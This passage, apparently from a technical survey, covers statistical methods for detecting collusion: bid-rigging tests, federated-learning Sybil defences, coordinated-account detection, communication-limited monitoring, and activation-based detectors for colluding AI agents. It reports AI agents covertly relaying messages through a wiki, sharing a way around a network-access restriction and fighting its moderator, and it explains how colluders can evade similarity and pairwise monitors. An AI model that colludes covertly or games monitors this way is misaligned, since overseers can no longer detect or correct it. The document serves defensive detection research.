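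Bajari and Ye treated the two pairs as candidates for investigation. They asked two industry experts what profit margins were plausible, then calculated the margins that the bids implied if no firms colluded, if firms 2 and 4 did, or if firms 2 and 5 did. Collusion implied margins much higher than the experts believed, and the calculated probability of competition was close to 1. Bajari and Ye don't regard this as definitive, but it suggests that the correlation test had flagged firms that were competing.

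A known cartel would be a better test of recall. In *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, Imhof (2017) applied both tests to road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where every firm joined a cartel that rigged every contract from 1999 to April 2005. The firms met weekly to decide who would win and what the others would bid. Even so, 89% of the 133 pairs of firms tested passed the conditional independence test, and 68% passed the exchangeability test. After the cartel ended, the share that failed the independence test rose slightly, from 11% to 15%.

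One likely reason is that the cartel allocated contracts by free capacity and distance, which are also the main variables in the regression. Removing their influence probably removed much of the evidence of collusion. A simpler screen, based on how close together the bids for a contract are, marked 82% of the cartel's contracts as suspicious.

A cartel can also pass both of Bajari and Ye's tests in theory. If every firm calculates its competitive bid and then adds 10%, the bids remain independent and exchangeable.

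### Fake participants and synchronised accounts

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without revealing their data. Each device sends a server an *update*, a list of proposed changes to the model, and the server averages the updates. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) shows how easily fake participants can exploit this. Ten honest participants each held images of one handwritten digit, and the attacker wanted the model to read 1s as 7s. One fake participant made the model misread 36% of 1s this way, and two made it misread 96%.

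The server can't tell whether a single update is malicious, because honest participants hold different data and their updates vary a lot. FoolsGold, a defence by Fung and colleagues, looks for participants whose updates are too similar. It calculates the cosine similarity of each pair, and the closer a participant's closest match, the more it reduces that participant's influence. Fung and colleagues compare the angle between updates rather than the distance because an attacker can easily change an update's length, but changing its direction weakens the attack.

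FoolsGold's full design compares the sum of each participant's updates over many rounds, because two fake participants may send quite different updates in any one round. But most of the experiments compared only the current updates. FoolsGold prevented even the largest attack, which had 990 fake participants and 10 honest ones.

An existing defence, Multi-Krum, discards the updates that lie furthest from the others. It fails once attackers exceed about a third of the participants, because the honest updates then start to look like outliers. FoolsGold, by contrast, did worst against a single attacker, because a lone attacker has no accomplices sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside methods that detect small numbers of attackers.

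Social networks face a similar problem on a much larger scale. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used to find accounts acting in loose synchrony. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a page or an internet address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If one account performs 40 actions in a week and another performs 50, with 30 matches between them, their similarity is 30/(40 + 50 − 30), or 0.5.

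SynchroTrap links accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram, about 1.9 million of them previously undetected. Security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts in each sample were malicious. This is strong evidence that the alarms were accurate, but it doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many malicious accounts the system missed.

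SynchroTrap's accuracy came partly from ignoring small clusters. Facebook's security team found that almost all accounts in clusters of more than 200 were malicious, so SynchroTrap discarded smaller clusters. This limit would exclude a cartel of six bidders.

Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, which makes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ pairs. SynchroTrap avoids most of these comparisons by comparing only accounts that share a target or an internet address. This let a cluster of 200 machines process a day's data in a few hours and combine a week's results in about 15 hours. CopyCatch, an earlier Facebook system, looked for groups that liked the same pages at about the same time. It assumed that an account could like a page only once, and Cao and colleagues say the computation it needs would grow exponentially if accounts could repeat an action.

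The shortcut works because attackers have limited resources. They control many accounts from a few machines, and their customers want a certain number of likes by a deadline. Attackers could spread the activity over more time and more addresses, but this would be slower and more expensive. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to any trace of behaviour that accounts might share.

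### Common causes

The main objection to all these methods is that nodes can be related for innocent reasons. Suppose two honest agents consult the same price feed and each follows its recommendation 95% of the time. Without any contact, they match in 90.5% of rounds, slightly more often than the colluders in the supplier example. More data won't help, because the relation is real and extra rounds only strengthen the evidence for it.

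A common cause may also affect just one pair. Bajari and Ye point out that two firms might always use a quote from the same subcontractor, which would make their bids move together in a way the regression can't explain.

One remedy is to condition on the shared input, as Bajari and Ye do with costs. In the price-feed example, the centre would look only at departures from the recommendation. If the agents depart independently, they do so together in about 2.5 of every 1,000 rounds. If they coordinate their departures, they could do so in as many as 50. This test is much fairer, but it needs far more data because most rounds contain no departures.

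Conditioning at the centre works only if the common causes have been identified. Bajari and Ye's first regression left out firms' experience in the state, and many pairs of firms failed the tests. Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors, who immediately explained that familiarity with state regulations mattered. Adding a variable for it removed many of the apparent signs of collusion. The contractors had no such explanation for firms 2 and 4, or for firms 2 and 5.

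Conditioning on too much can also hide collusion. If the colluders agree to use the price feed as their secret signal, accounting for the feed removes the evidence, much as accounting for capacity and distance probably did in Ticino.

If the centre can't list the common causes, it can compare the suspected group with honest groups that share them. For AI agents, the centre can run the same models on the same tasks without giving them an opportunity to collude, then set the threshold from those runs. The comparison is less reliable if the groups differ in ways other than collusion. For example, agents that have a legitimate reason to talk will probably be more alike than agents that never communicate.

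Shuffling the data is an easier substitute, but it can also remove correlations produced by the common cause. Riedl studied groups of agents that all received the same feedback after each round, so their guesses could move together without any coordination. Shifting each agent's record in time breaks both the link between agents and their shared response to the feedback. As a further check, Riedl removed the changes over time that the agents shared and compared the results with a baseline without coordination.

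A third approach is to compare relations inside a suspected group with relations to outsiders. If a shared task makes everyone more alike, it raises both, and only the difference is suspicious. Berg and colleagues use the ratio

R = average mutual information between members of the same group / average mutual information between members of different groups.

If the average mutual information is 0.5 bits inside the groups and 0.4 between them, the ratio R is 1.25 and the division into groups means little. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.05, R is 10. To find the groups, the method treats the agents as a network with links weighted by mutual information, and searches for the split that cuts the weakest links.

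The contrast with outsiders fails if an innocent cause affects only some of the agents. In one of Berg and colleagues' experiments, twelve simple agents formed three groups of four, and the agents in each group received the same target as input. This shared input alone could make their internal states related, even though the method was supposed to detect coalitions. Berg and colleagues warn that mutual information can't distinguish direct interaction from common inputs. The contrast also fails if everyone colludes, as in Ticino, because there are no honest outsiders.

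Fung and colleagues tested how much shared data FoolsGold could tolerate. They varied the data overlap among honest participants, and separately among fake ones, from none to samples of the same data. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time in every combination, because random sampling still made the honest updates differ. But in another experiment FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest participant for resembling the attacker. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also notes that honest nodes may produce similar updates, which could cause more false alarms.

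Correlation-based detection depends on what the observed correlation is compared with. Over about six weeks in 2026, thousands of AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board, where they exchanged answers to research tasks and shared a way around a restriction on their network access. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tests whether different agents edited the same page within 24 hours of each other more often than expected by chance, which it estimates by shuffling the agents' names 2,000 times.

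The first result had a p-value of 0.0005, but it was an error. Murtuza had accidentally selected only pairs of edits by different agents before running the test, so all 2,286,667 pairs counted as evidence of coordination and no shuffle could match that number.

In the corrected test, 88.6% of 27,162 pairs came from different agents, a significantly lower share than after shuffling. Agents often made several edits in a row to the same page, and this outweighed any tendency to follow each other. The test therefore failed to detect coordination that was evident from the edits themselves, about 32% of which contained the language that agents used to relay messages.

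Murtuza excluded eight general pages from this test, including the wiki's front page, because almost every visiting agent edited them. Including them would have increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, and most of these would have reflected a shared interest in a few busy pages. Murtuza kept the front page in the other analyses because agents repeatedly fought the wiki's moderator there.

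### When collusion makes agents less alike

Similarity is a poor way to detect colluders who divide the work or take turns. A and B avoid quoting the same price, so a detector that looks only for unusually similar bidders would rank them as the least suspicious pair. In the supplier example, the centre could also raise an alarm at four or fewer matches in 20 rounds. This would catch colluders who avoid each other but would double the false-alarm rate to 1.2%.

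The same pair may also behave alike on some occasions and differently on others. Firms 9 and 15 in the Ticino cartel both bid on 62 contracts, and their residuals had a correlation of only −0.06 because two opposite patterns almost cancelled out. The correlation was 0.35 on the 50 contracts where both were covering for another winner, and −0.89 on the 12 where one of them covered for the other.

Imhof then repeated the independence test using only contracts that one of the two firms had won. Of the 35 pairs with at least five such contracts, 24 (69%) failed. This is much higher than 11%, but selecting contracts this way lowers the correlation even for honest firms, because the winner's bid must be lower than the loser's. With six equally strong, independent bidders, the correlation would be about −0.4. That is probably too weak to explain most of the failures, given how few such contracts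 each pair had, but an investigator should compare the result with that from honest auctions selected the same way.

Attackers can also reduce their similarity on purpose. Suppose that two fake participants in federated learning both want to send the update a. They could instead send a + ζ and a − ζ, where ζ is random noise at right angles to a. The server still receives a total of 2a, but the cosine similarity of the two updates is

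(|a|² − |ζ|²) / (|a|² + |ζ|²).

If the noise is as large as the attack, the similarity is 0, and if it is twice as large, the similarity is −0.6. FoolsGold is designed to limit this by comparing only the parts of an update that strongly affect the model's predictions, which gives the attacker less room to add harmless noise.

Low similarity has innocent causes too. In Riedl's experiments, ten agents each proposed a number, and the total had to equal a hidden target. They couldn't communicate, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to take different roles. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), shared direction and different roles predicted success only in combination. An honest team may therefore have the same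 mixture of similarity and difference as a colluding one.

### Patterns among three or more agents

Even a detector that accounts for both similarity and avoidance can miss a group if it only examines pairs. Suppose that agents C and D choose North or South at random, and agent E chooses North exactly when C and D differ (the *exclusive-or* function from computer science). Each agent chooses North half the time and every pair matches half the time, as they would if the agents were independent, but any two of the choices determine the third.

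All three pairwise correlations and mutual informations are zero, however long the agents continue. *Total correlation*, which Berg and colleagues describe but don't use in their detector, reveals the pattern. It is the sum of the agents' individual entropies minus the entropy of the whole group, which here is 3 − 2 = 1 bit per round. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses the term *synergistic information* for information that two sources provide only when considered jointly. C's and D's choices together provide this kind of information about E's.

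Riedl tests for such effects by measuring how well three agents together predict the group's next error, then subtracting how well the best pair among them predicts it. A positive difference means no pair contains all the information that the three together have about that error. Small samples can inflate this measure even more than they inflate ordinary mutual information, because three agents have more possible combinations of behaviour than two.

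The search also becomes harder as the colluding group grows. A thousand agents form about 166 million groups of three. If colluders follow the exclusive-or pattern perfectly, 34 rounds bring the expected number of innocent groups flagged below 0.01. A perfect pattern among ten agents would need only 85 rounds, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten to check. With slightly more than a thousand rounds, linear algebra could find a perfect pattern without checking every group. This fails if the colluders occasionally break the pattern, and computer scientists know of no fast general replacement.

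Most real schemes are probably easier to detect, because they produce at least a weak correlation between pairs of firms. If three firms choose at random which of them submits the only low bid on each contract, each pair's bids have a correlation of −0.5. With ten firms, the correlation is −0.11, and a test on a single pair would need about 300 contracts to reach significance at the 5% level. A joint test of all ten firms needs far fewer. If ten honest firms each bid low independently a tenth of the time, exactly one of them does so on about 39% of contracts, and the chance that this happens on 20 contracts in a row is about one in 170 million.

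## What each approach must transmit and what it loses

The correlation tests above assume that the centre has a record of what every node did in every round. If the nodes send summaries instead, the centre receives and stores less data, but the summaries may leave out the relation the tests are meant to detect.

### The data-processing inequality

No test on a summary of a node's data can distinguish the two hypotheses better than the best test on the raw data, because a centre with the raw data could compute the summary and run the same test, with the same false-alarm rate and recall.

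Information theory expresses this as a limit on the amount of evidence. *Relative entropy* is the average log likelihood ratio:

D(p₁‖p₀) = the average of log₂ [p₁(x)/p₀(x)] over data x from the anomaly.

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit of evidence doubles the likelihood ratio. If a node reduces its data x to a message m, the evidence splits into two parts:

evidence in x = evidence in m + average evidence left in x once m is known.

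The last term is never negative, so m contains at most as much evidence as x. This is the *data-processing inequality*. It applies to every step in a chain, so a score can't contain more evidence than the activations it is computed from, and a vote can't contain more than the score.

Compression loses no information when the last term is zero, in which case m is a *sufficient statistic*. Suppose that an honest bidder quotes low on half of contracts and a corrupt bidder on 70%, independently each time. The number of low bids in twenty contracts is then sufficient, because once that number is known, every order of the bids is equally likely for both kinds of bidder. A monitor can therefore send the centre this count in 5 bits instead of all twenty bids.

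The same count loses most of the evidence about A and B, the two bidders who never quote the same price. If A quoted low ten times, B must have done so too. An honest bidder would do this 18% of the time, so the two counts multiply the likelihood ratio by only about 5.7, whereas the full records multiply it by a million. On average, the counts keep 3.2 of the 20 bits of evidence. Five actual bids from each monitor would multiply the ratio by 32.

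A summary can keep all the information needed to find anomalous nodes but lose nearly all the information needed to find anomalous relations between them, so whether it is sufficient depends on what the centre is testing for.

The inequality applies to a centre that knows both probability distributions. If the centre has to learn them from a hundred runs, it may do better with four scores than with 20,480 activations, as in the earlier calculation.

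### One bit from each node

Suppose that the nodes are independent and that the anomaly raises every node's mean score by the same small amount. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If each node sends only whether its score is above a threshold t, the share of the evidence that survives is

φ(t)² / [Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))],

where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t and Φ(t) is the area to the left of t. The numerator reflects how much a small shift changes the chance of a vote, and the denominator is the random variation in the votes.

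| Threshold | Honest nodes above it | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 34% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 7% |

The best threshold is the honest mean, where the formula gives 2/π. At that threshold, about 157 nodes that each send this bit are as informative as 100 that send exact scores.

Half of all honest nodes would set this bit to "suspicious", so it means little as a local alarm. A stricter threshold would make local alarms more meaningful, but at a local false-alarm rate of 1% the centre would lose 93% of the evidence. When an anomaly affects many nodes slightly, it is better for them to report whether they are above average and leave the decision to the centre. Strict thresholds make more sense when the anomaly affects a few nodes strongly.

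The benefit of each extra bit shrinks quickly. For a weak shift, the best two-bit message keeps 88% of the evidence and the best three-bit message keeps 97%.

A designer with a limited number of bits may prefer many sensors that send crude messages to a few that send detailed ones. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2003), in *Decentralized detection in sensor networks*, studied sensors that share a wireless channel of limited capacity. They assumed that the designer can add as many sensors as the bit limit allows, and that the sensors' observations are independent in each state. One-bit sensors are then optimal if a single bit keeps more than half the information in an exact reading. Any longer message uses at least two bits and can't contain more information than the exact reading, so it provides at most half that information per bit.

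At 64%, the weak shift meets this condition. With a limit of 1,000 bits, the options are:

| Sensors | Bits from each | Equivalent number of exact readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 637 |
| 500 | 2 | 441 |
| 333 | 3 | 322 |

Chamberland and Veeravalli explain in their 2007 review that the condition holds more generally for detecting a known signal in Gaussian noise. They measure information by its effect on the overall probability of error and call this measure Chernoff information.

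The result is less useful when the number of nodes is fixed. A committee of four AI agents has only four sources of evidence, so any spare capacity should go towards more detailed messages. Nearby sensors may also share noise, which makes each extra sensor less informative. In one of the review's examples, adding sensors helps despite this correlation, but in other cases it may not.

Sending fewer bits per message may not save much. Chamberland and Veeravalli point out that a sensor's message can be smaller than its packet header. An IPv4 header takes at least 160 bits, so a packet carrying a one-bit vote is almost as large as one carrying a 32-bit score. Sending fewer messages may save more. A sensor can stay silent when it has nothing informative to report, or switch itself off when an event is unlikely. According to the review, accepting a very small increase in the average detection delay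 can more than double a sensor's expected lifetime.

The review also describes a way to add the sensors' log likelihood ratios in the radio channel itself. All the sensors transmit their ratios as amplitudes at the same time, and the signals add up, so the centre receives the sum directly. This saves a lot of bandwidth but requires precise synchronisation, and the centre doesn't receive the individual ratios.

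### Testing two sources for dependence

If the evidence is in the relation between nodes, a good summary must preserve it. Rudolf Ahlswede and Imre Csiszár solved the basic version of this problem in 1986. In their version, one monitor observes a source X and may send at most R bits per round. The receiver sees another source, Y, in full and must decide whether X and Y are related in a known way or independent. Each source, taken alone, has the same distribution in both cases.

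Wu and Watanabe (2026), in *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence*, give Ahlswede and Csiszár's formula for the best error exponent:

E(R) = max I(U; Y), over all U with I(U; X) ≤ R.

Here U is a blurred copy that the monitor makes from X without seeing Y. Sending the copy takes I(U; X) bits per round, and I(U; Y) measures how much the copy reveals about Y. The best copy is the one that reveals the most about Y within the limit on bits per round.

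If the miss rate is held below a fixed limit, the probability of mistaking independent sources for related ones after n rounds is roughly 2^(−nE(R)), where E(R) is the rate at which this probability falls. These mistakes are false alarms if the relation is the anomaly.

Take the two agents that match on 90% of their supplier choices when they collude. If the first monitor sends every choice, the exponent is the full mutual information, 0.53 bits per round. At half a bit per round, the monitor can encode long blocks of choices so that the receiver reconstructs 89% of them correctly. The reconstructed choices then match the other agent's in

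0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1 = 81.2%

of rounds, which gives an exponent of about 0.30.

| What the first monitor sends | Bits per round | Error exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Every choice | 1 | 0.53 |
| A blurred copy of every choice | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Every second choice, exactly | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| An alarm based on its own agent's frequencies | Almost 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because each agent chooses North half the time whether or not it colludes. Sending the exact frequency would not raise the exponent. For A and B, the counts preserve 3.2 bits of evidence after twenty contracts but only about 6.5 bits after 2,000, so the evidence per contract shrinks towards zero. The loss therefore depends on what the monitors' bits encode as well as how many they send.

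A false-alarm probability of one in a million requires about 20 bits of evidence. By these exponents, that takes about 38 rounds if the monitor sends every choice and 66 if it sends half a bit per round. The monitor sends 38 bits in total in the first case and 33 in the second, so heavier compression saves a little bandwidth but delays the decision. These figures are rough because the exponents describe very long records. In a short conversation, sending every second choice is much simpler and nearly as good.

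Tolerating more missed cases doesn't change E(R) if the length limit applies to every message, according to *Strong Converse for Hypothesis Testing Against Independence over a Two-Hop Network* (2018). It does help if the limit applies to the average message length, as Salehkalaibar and Wigger (2019) showed in *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Variable-Length Coding*. The monitor can then send a single 0 in, say, 10% of cases, which the receiver treats as a verdict of independence. This reduces average traffic by about 10% without changing the exponent, and adds at most 10 percentage points to the miss rate.

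Most of the examples so far have instead fixed the false-alarm rate and tried to reduce misses, which have a different exponent. For the same two agents, the exponent for misses is 0.74 if the monitor sends every choice. At half a bit per round, it is about 0.51, according to the formula Wu and Watanabe derived. They also disproved a conjecture by the information theorist Te Sun Han, whose formula would give about 0.37. Halving the transmission therefore reduces the exponent for misses by about 31%, compared with 43% for false alarms.

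These results apply to two sources, one of which the receiver sees in full, and a relation that the designer can specify in advance. If the sources may be related under both hypotheses but in different ways, researchers know the exact exponent only in special cases. Discovering an unknown relation among many compressed sources is harder still.

### Sending data only when it changes

Lakhina and colleagues' method for network traffic needs readings from every link. Sending one reading per link every ten minutes takes little bandwidth, but many anomalies last only seconds. Reading the links every second would produce 600 times as much data.

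Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, in *In-Network PCA and Anomaly Detection*, reduced the traffic by having each monitor stay silent while its readings remain predictable. The method works as follows:

1. The coordinator gives each monitor a tolerance, called its *slack*.
2. Each monitor sends a prediction, which is the average of its last five readings.
3. While new readings stay within the slack of the prediction, the monitor sends nothing and the coordinator uses the prediction in their place.
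4. When a reading falls outside that range, the monitor sends it along with a new prediction.
5. The coordinator runs principal component analysis on its approximate table and raises an alarm when the residual is too large.

When a monitor sends nothing, the coordinator can infer that the link is still close to its prediction. The coordinator needs precise data only when an anomaly might be near, which is when the monitors tend to send more.

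Huang and colleagues simulated the method on a week of data, about 41,000 readings, from the 41 links of the Abilene network. The data contained 7 real anomalies, and the researchers injected another 70. With a tolerance of 1.5% for errors in the principal components' variances, the monitors sent less than 10% of the data. The miss rate was about 4% and the false-alarm rate about 6%.

That greatly reduces the data sent, but if the 6% is a share of normal intervals, it means nearly 60 false alarms a week, whereas the centralised method's threshold was set for about 5. An operator might prefer to send more data to get fewer false alarms.

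The follow-up, *Communication-Efficient Online Detection of Network-Wide Anomalies*, lets the operator choose how much the false-alarm probability may rise. The coordinator calculates slacks that keep the rise within that limit. Slacks can differ between monitors, depending on how variable each link is and how much it affects the joint test. With less than 10% of the data, Huang and colleagues could guarantee a detection error no more than 4% above that of the full-data method, and the actual errors were almost the same. An operator could therefore take readings ten times as often with the same traffic as the full-data method.

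Any pattern that stays within the slack on every link is still lost. If colluders could coordinate through fluctuations that small, the coordinator would have only unchanged predictions to work with. The method suits the surges that Lakhina and colleagues studied because a large surge moves at least some links well away from their predictions.

### Storage and bandwidth for AI agents

An AI agent's activations take up far more space than its messages. The probes of Mohsin and Rahman read three of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, at the last token of each message. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The agents could write up to 512 tokens at a time. If each layer has 5,120 activations and each activation takes two bytes, the sizes are:

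| What the monitor sends for one message | Size |
|---|---|
| All 40 layers at all 512 tokens | 210 MB |
| Three layers at the last token | 31 KB |
| The text | About 2 KB |
| One score | 4 bytes |
| One vote | 1 bit |

Reading only the last token already compresses the data drastically. Reducing the three layers to a single score shrinks it by a further factor of 7,680, and reducing that score to a vote shrinks it by another factor of 32.

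Mohsin and Rahman's raw activations take up about 120 GB. Their two main sets of episodes contain roughly 83,000 public messages. For those messages, the last-token activations from three layers would take up only about 2.5 GB, so the 120 GB presumably includes more layers, models or repeated runs. The scores for the same messages would take up about 330 KB and the votes about 10 KB.

A company that runs thousands of agents can easily handle data on this scale. Sending 120 GB over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes less than three hours. Keeping three layers at the last token for each of the 70,000 messages and files on the OpenAI agents' unsanctioned board would take only about 2 GB. Keeping every layer at every token would take about 15 TB if each item were 512 tokens long.

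Activations are determined by the model's weights and the text in its context, including private instructions and its own output, so by the data-processing inequality they contain no information beyond these. Someone who has the weights and all of the text can recompute the activations later, so it may be enough to store the text, which takes less space. Mohsin and Rahman take this approach, publishing the episodes and a script for regenerating the activations. The recomputed activations may differ slightly from the originals, since their study used one compressed format of the weights to generate messages and another to extract activations.

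Activations therefore contain no evidence beyond what is in the weights and the full context. A probe may still outperform a monitor that reads public messages, because those messages are only part of the context and the model has already done useful computation on the full context.

### When bandwidth is not the limit

If one company runs every agent, it can run the probe on the same computer as the model. Scoring three layers takes about 15,000 multiplications, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to generate the message. The company can send the scores to a fusion centre and keep the text in case it later wants to run a joint test. It is usually short of confirmed cases of collusion, or of honest runs for setting a strict threshold, and extra bandwidth would not provide either.

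When different companies own the agents, the main question is what they are willing to share. Mohsin and Rahman note that outsiders can't probe a closed model they reach only through an interface. The owners could run the probes themselves and share the scores. The inequality offers them some protection, since a one-bit vote can reveal at most one bit about a confidential prompt. But the protection weakens as messages accumulate, because a thousand votes could reveal up to a thousand bits.

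If owners share only scores, the centre also can't check whether they reported them honestly, or go back to the activations to look for a relation that the scores left out. Cryptographic methods for computing on private inputs could in principle let the owners run a joint test without showing each other their data, but this would take much more computation.

Sometimes the centre already has the data it needs. For example, the buyer has all six firms' bids. Activations would take far more resources to collect, and might still contain less accessible evidence about A and B than twenty pairs of one-bit prices.

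The table compares the approaches for agents with the model and probe described above. The entries for information kept apply to a centre that knows the relevant probability distributions.

| Approach | Information kept | Sent per agent per message | Training data needed | Patterns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised fusion of activations | All the information in the activations sent | About 246,000 bits | Enough runs to learn how all the nodes' features vary together, often far more than are available | None that the activations reveal, in principle; in practice, any that the centre has too few runs to learn |
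| Decision-level fusion of scores | All the local evidence if the scores are likelihood ratios, but often little about relations | 32 bits | Labelled examples to train the probe, and honest groups to set the threshold | Relations between nodes that each look normal |
| Decision-level fusion of votes | For a weak shift, 64% of the local evidence at best and 7% with a strict threshold | 1 bit | The same as for scores, plus each monitor's recall and false-alarm rate if the centre weights the votes | The same as for scores, plus many weak shifts |
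| Correlation-based detection | Evidence in the relations tested, but none from how odd each node looks alone | 1 bit for a choice between two options, or about 246,000 for activations | No examples of collusion, but honest groups with the same common causes | A lone deceiver, and relations that the test doesn't measure, such as three-way patterns in a test of pairs |

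## Detecting collusion among AI agents without labels or internal access

A company that runs all the agents can train a probe on their activations, but only if it has examples of collusion. These are scarce because colluding agents try to look normal, and people can't label cases they haven't noticed. Researchers usually create examples by telling agents to collude, so the probe learns schemes that the researchers thought of in advance. Nobody had prepared examples of what the agents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in 2026.

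A firm can't read the activations of its rivals' agents, or those of its own agents if they run on a closed model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, point out that successful collusion usually benefits the organisations whose agents take part, while consumers bear the cost. The owners with the most relevant activations may therefore have the least reason to share them. Even if they did, a centre couldn't directly compare activations from different models, because the models use different internal coordinates.

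Most of the methods below remove only one of these two requirements.

### J-PACT: comparing a pair with outsiders

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, remove the need for labelled examples of collusion. Their method, Jacobian Pair Contrast (J-PACT), looks for concepts that two agents share but the rest of the group does not. It still needs every agent's activations, and all the agents must run on the same model.

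J-PACT first translates activations into words, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how a small change at a middle layer of the model would affect the final layer, averaged over many prompts. This gives a direction in the activations for every word in the model's vocabulary. The method then works as follows:

1. After each public message, it approximates the agent's activations as a weighted sum of at most 25 of these directions. It divides the weights by their total, so that each concept has a share z.
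2. For agents i and j, it measures how strongly they share a concept by gᵢⱼ = √(zᵢzⱼ), which is zero if either agent lacks it.
3. It subtracts the average strength of the links between the pair and the outsiders. With N agents, the contrast is

   rᵢⱼ = max(0, gᵢⱼ − Σₖ(gᵢₖ + gⱼₖ) / [2(N − 2)]),

   where the sum runs over every outsider k.
4. It averages the contrast over layers and rounds, then over the concepts that the pair has at some point shared more strongly with each other than with outsiders.
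5. The highest-scoring pair supplies the score for the whole run.

In the example below, A and B are colluding and C and D are honest.

| Concept | A | B | C | D | Contrast for A and B | Contrast for C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "conceal" | 9% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 4.75% | 0 |
| "budget" | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| "standards" | 1% | 0% | 9% | 4% | 0 | 4.75% |

For "conceal", A and B have a link of √(9% × 4%) = 6%. Their four links to outsiders are 3%, 2%, 0 and 0, which average 1.25%, so the contrast is 6% − 1.25% = 4.75%. "Budget" has no effect because it appears in every agent's activations as a result of the task.

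The honest pair scores exactly as high as the colluding pair because C and D share a concept that A and B mostly lack. With four agents, the outsiders to one pair are the other pair, so J-PACT subtracts the same amount from both scores. It can separate the two pairs, but the contrast doesn't show which one is colluding, so an investigator has to examine the shared concepts or other evidence.

This ambiguity should shrink in larger groups. If two of six agents collude and the four honest ones all share a concept equally, two of the four agents outside each honest pair also share it, which halves the pair's contrast. With ten agents, two of them colluding, the contrast falls to a quarter of its value in a group of four. The contrast between colluding agents also falls as more agents join them, and it disappears if everyone colludes. Molinari and Bettineschi tested only pairs of colluders in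 groups of four.

### How well J-PACT works

The tests used NARCBench, the benchmark by Rose and colleagues. In its Core runs, four agents discuss a decision and vote, and two of them may have secret instructions to steer the result. In Stego, one card player covertly tells another about the cards. In the Transfer tasks, the agents have different roles. The table gives the average AUROC over four open-weight models.

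| Runs | Supervised probes | J-PACT | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.993 | 0.921 | 0.745 |
| Stego | 0.999 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Transfer | 0.729 | 0.519 | 0.652 |

The word list is simpler and also needs no labelled runs. It scores each agent on 18 words such as "fraud" and "conceal", then averages the two highest scores. This is decision-level fusion, while J-PACT is correlation-based detection on pooled activations.

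On Core, J-PACT kept about 85% of the supervised probes' advantage over guessing, even though it had never had an example of collusion. Its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 across the four models, while the word list's ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. The Stego result is less informative because the word list separated every colluding run from every honest one on all four models, so a detector didn't need to compare agents there.

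A separate experiment with one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, suggests why the contrast works on Core. Molinari and Bettineschi searched each agent's activations just before it replied for words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. They found such words in 86 of 100 colluders, and in 33 of the same agents when given honest instructions. In 35 of 50 colluding runs, the two colluders shared one of these words that no other agent had. Any pair of agents did so in only 4 of 50 honest runs. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, since they chose the words from those that were unusually common in colluders' activations.

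J-PACT performs close to chance on Transfer. It assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, so no honest pair has more in common than the group as a whole. But one Transfer task has a developer and three reviewers. The reviewers all think about reviewing, and if the developer doesn't, each pair of reviewers has a positive contrast even without collusion.

Transfer also provides only one observation of each agent, and J-PACT improves with more. Two honest agents may share a concept by chance in one round, but they are less likely to share it again in the next, so averaging over rounds reduces chance similarities and preserves any lasting relation. On Core, the average AUROC was 0.78 after one round, 0.90 after two and 0.92 after three. On Stego, it rose from 0.88 after one round to 0.99 after seven. Since J-PACT reached 0.78 on Core after a single round, a lack of observations probably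 doesn't explain the whole failure on Transfer.

Among the colluding runs that J-PACT flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate, the highest-scoring pair was either the colluders or the two honest agents in 99% of Core runs and all Stego runs. A randomly chosen pair would be one of these two a third of the time. Operators still need honest runs to set the threshold, but these are much easier to obtain than runs with confirmed collusion.

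### Agents that run on different models

J-PACT doesn't apply when agents run on different models. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which agents pass internal states directly to each other instead of writing messages. For each pair of models, they used normal exchanges to fit an adapter that translates one model's internal states into the other's coordinates.

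Their monitor also learns only from normal exchanges. It first measures how far a new exchange departs from them. It then compares the receiver's likely actions with those in a matching run where the exchange was blocked or harmless. It raises an alarm only if the exchange is both unusual and influential. A further check looks for rare internal features that might help explain the alarm.

In simulated auctions, the average AUROC was 0.993 for agents on the same model and 0.854 for agents on different models. For agents on the same model, measuring unusualness alone gave only 0.76. This is good evidence for testing an exchange's effects as well as how unusual it is. But the secret signal was fixed, the receivers had instructions to look for it, and the researchers already had the matching runs. A platform would have to produce those runs itself, which it can do only for models it hosts.

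### Tests on messages, tool calls and timing

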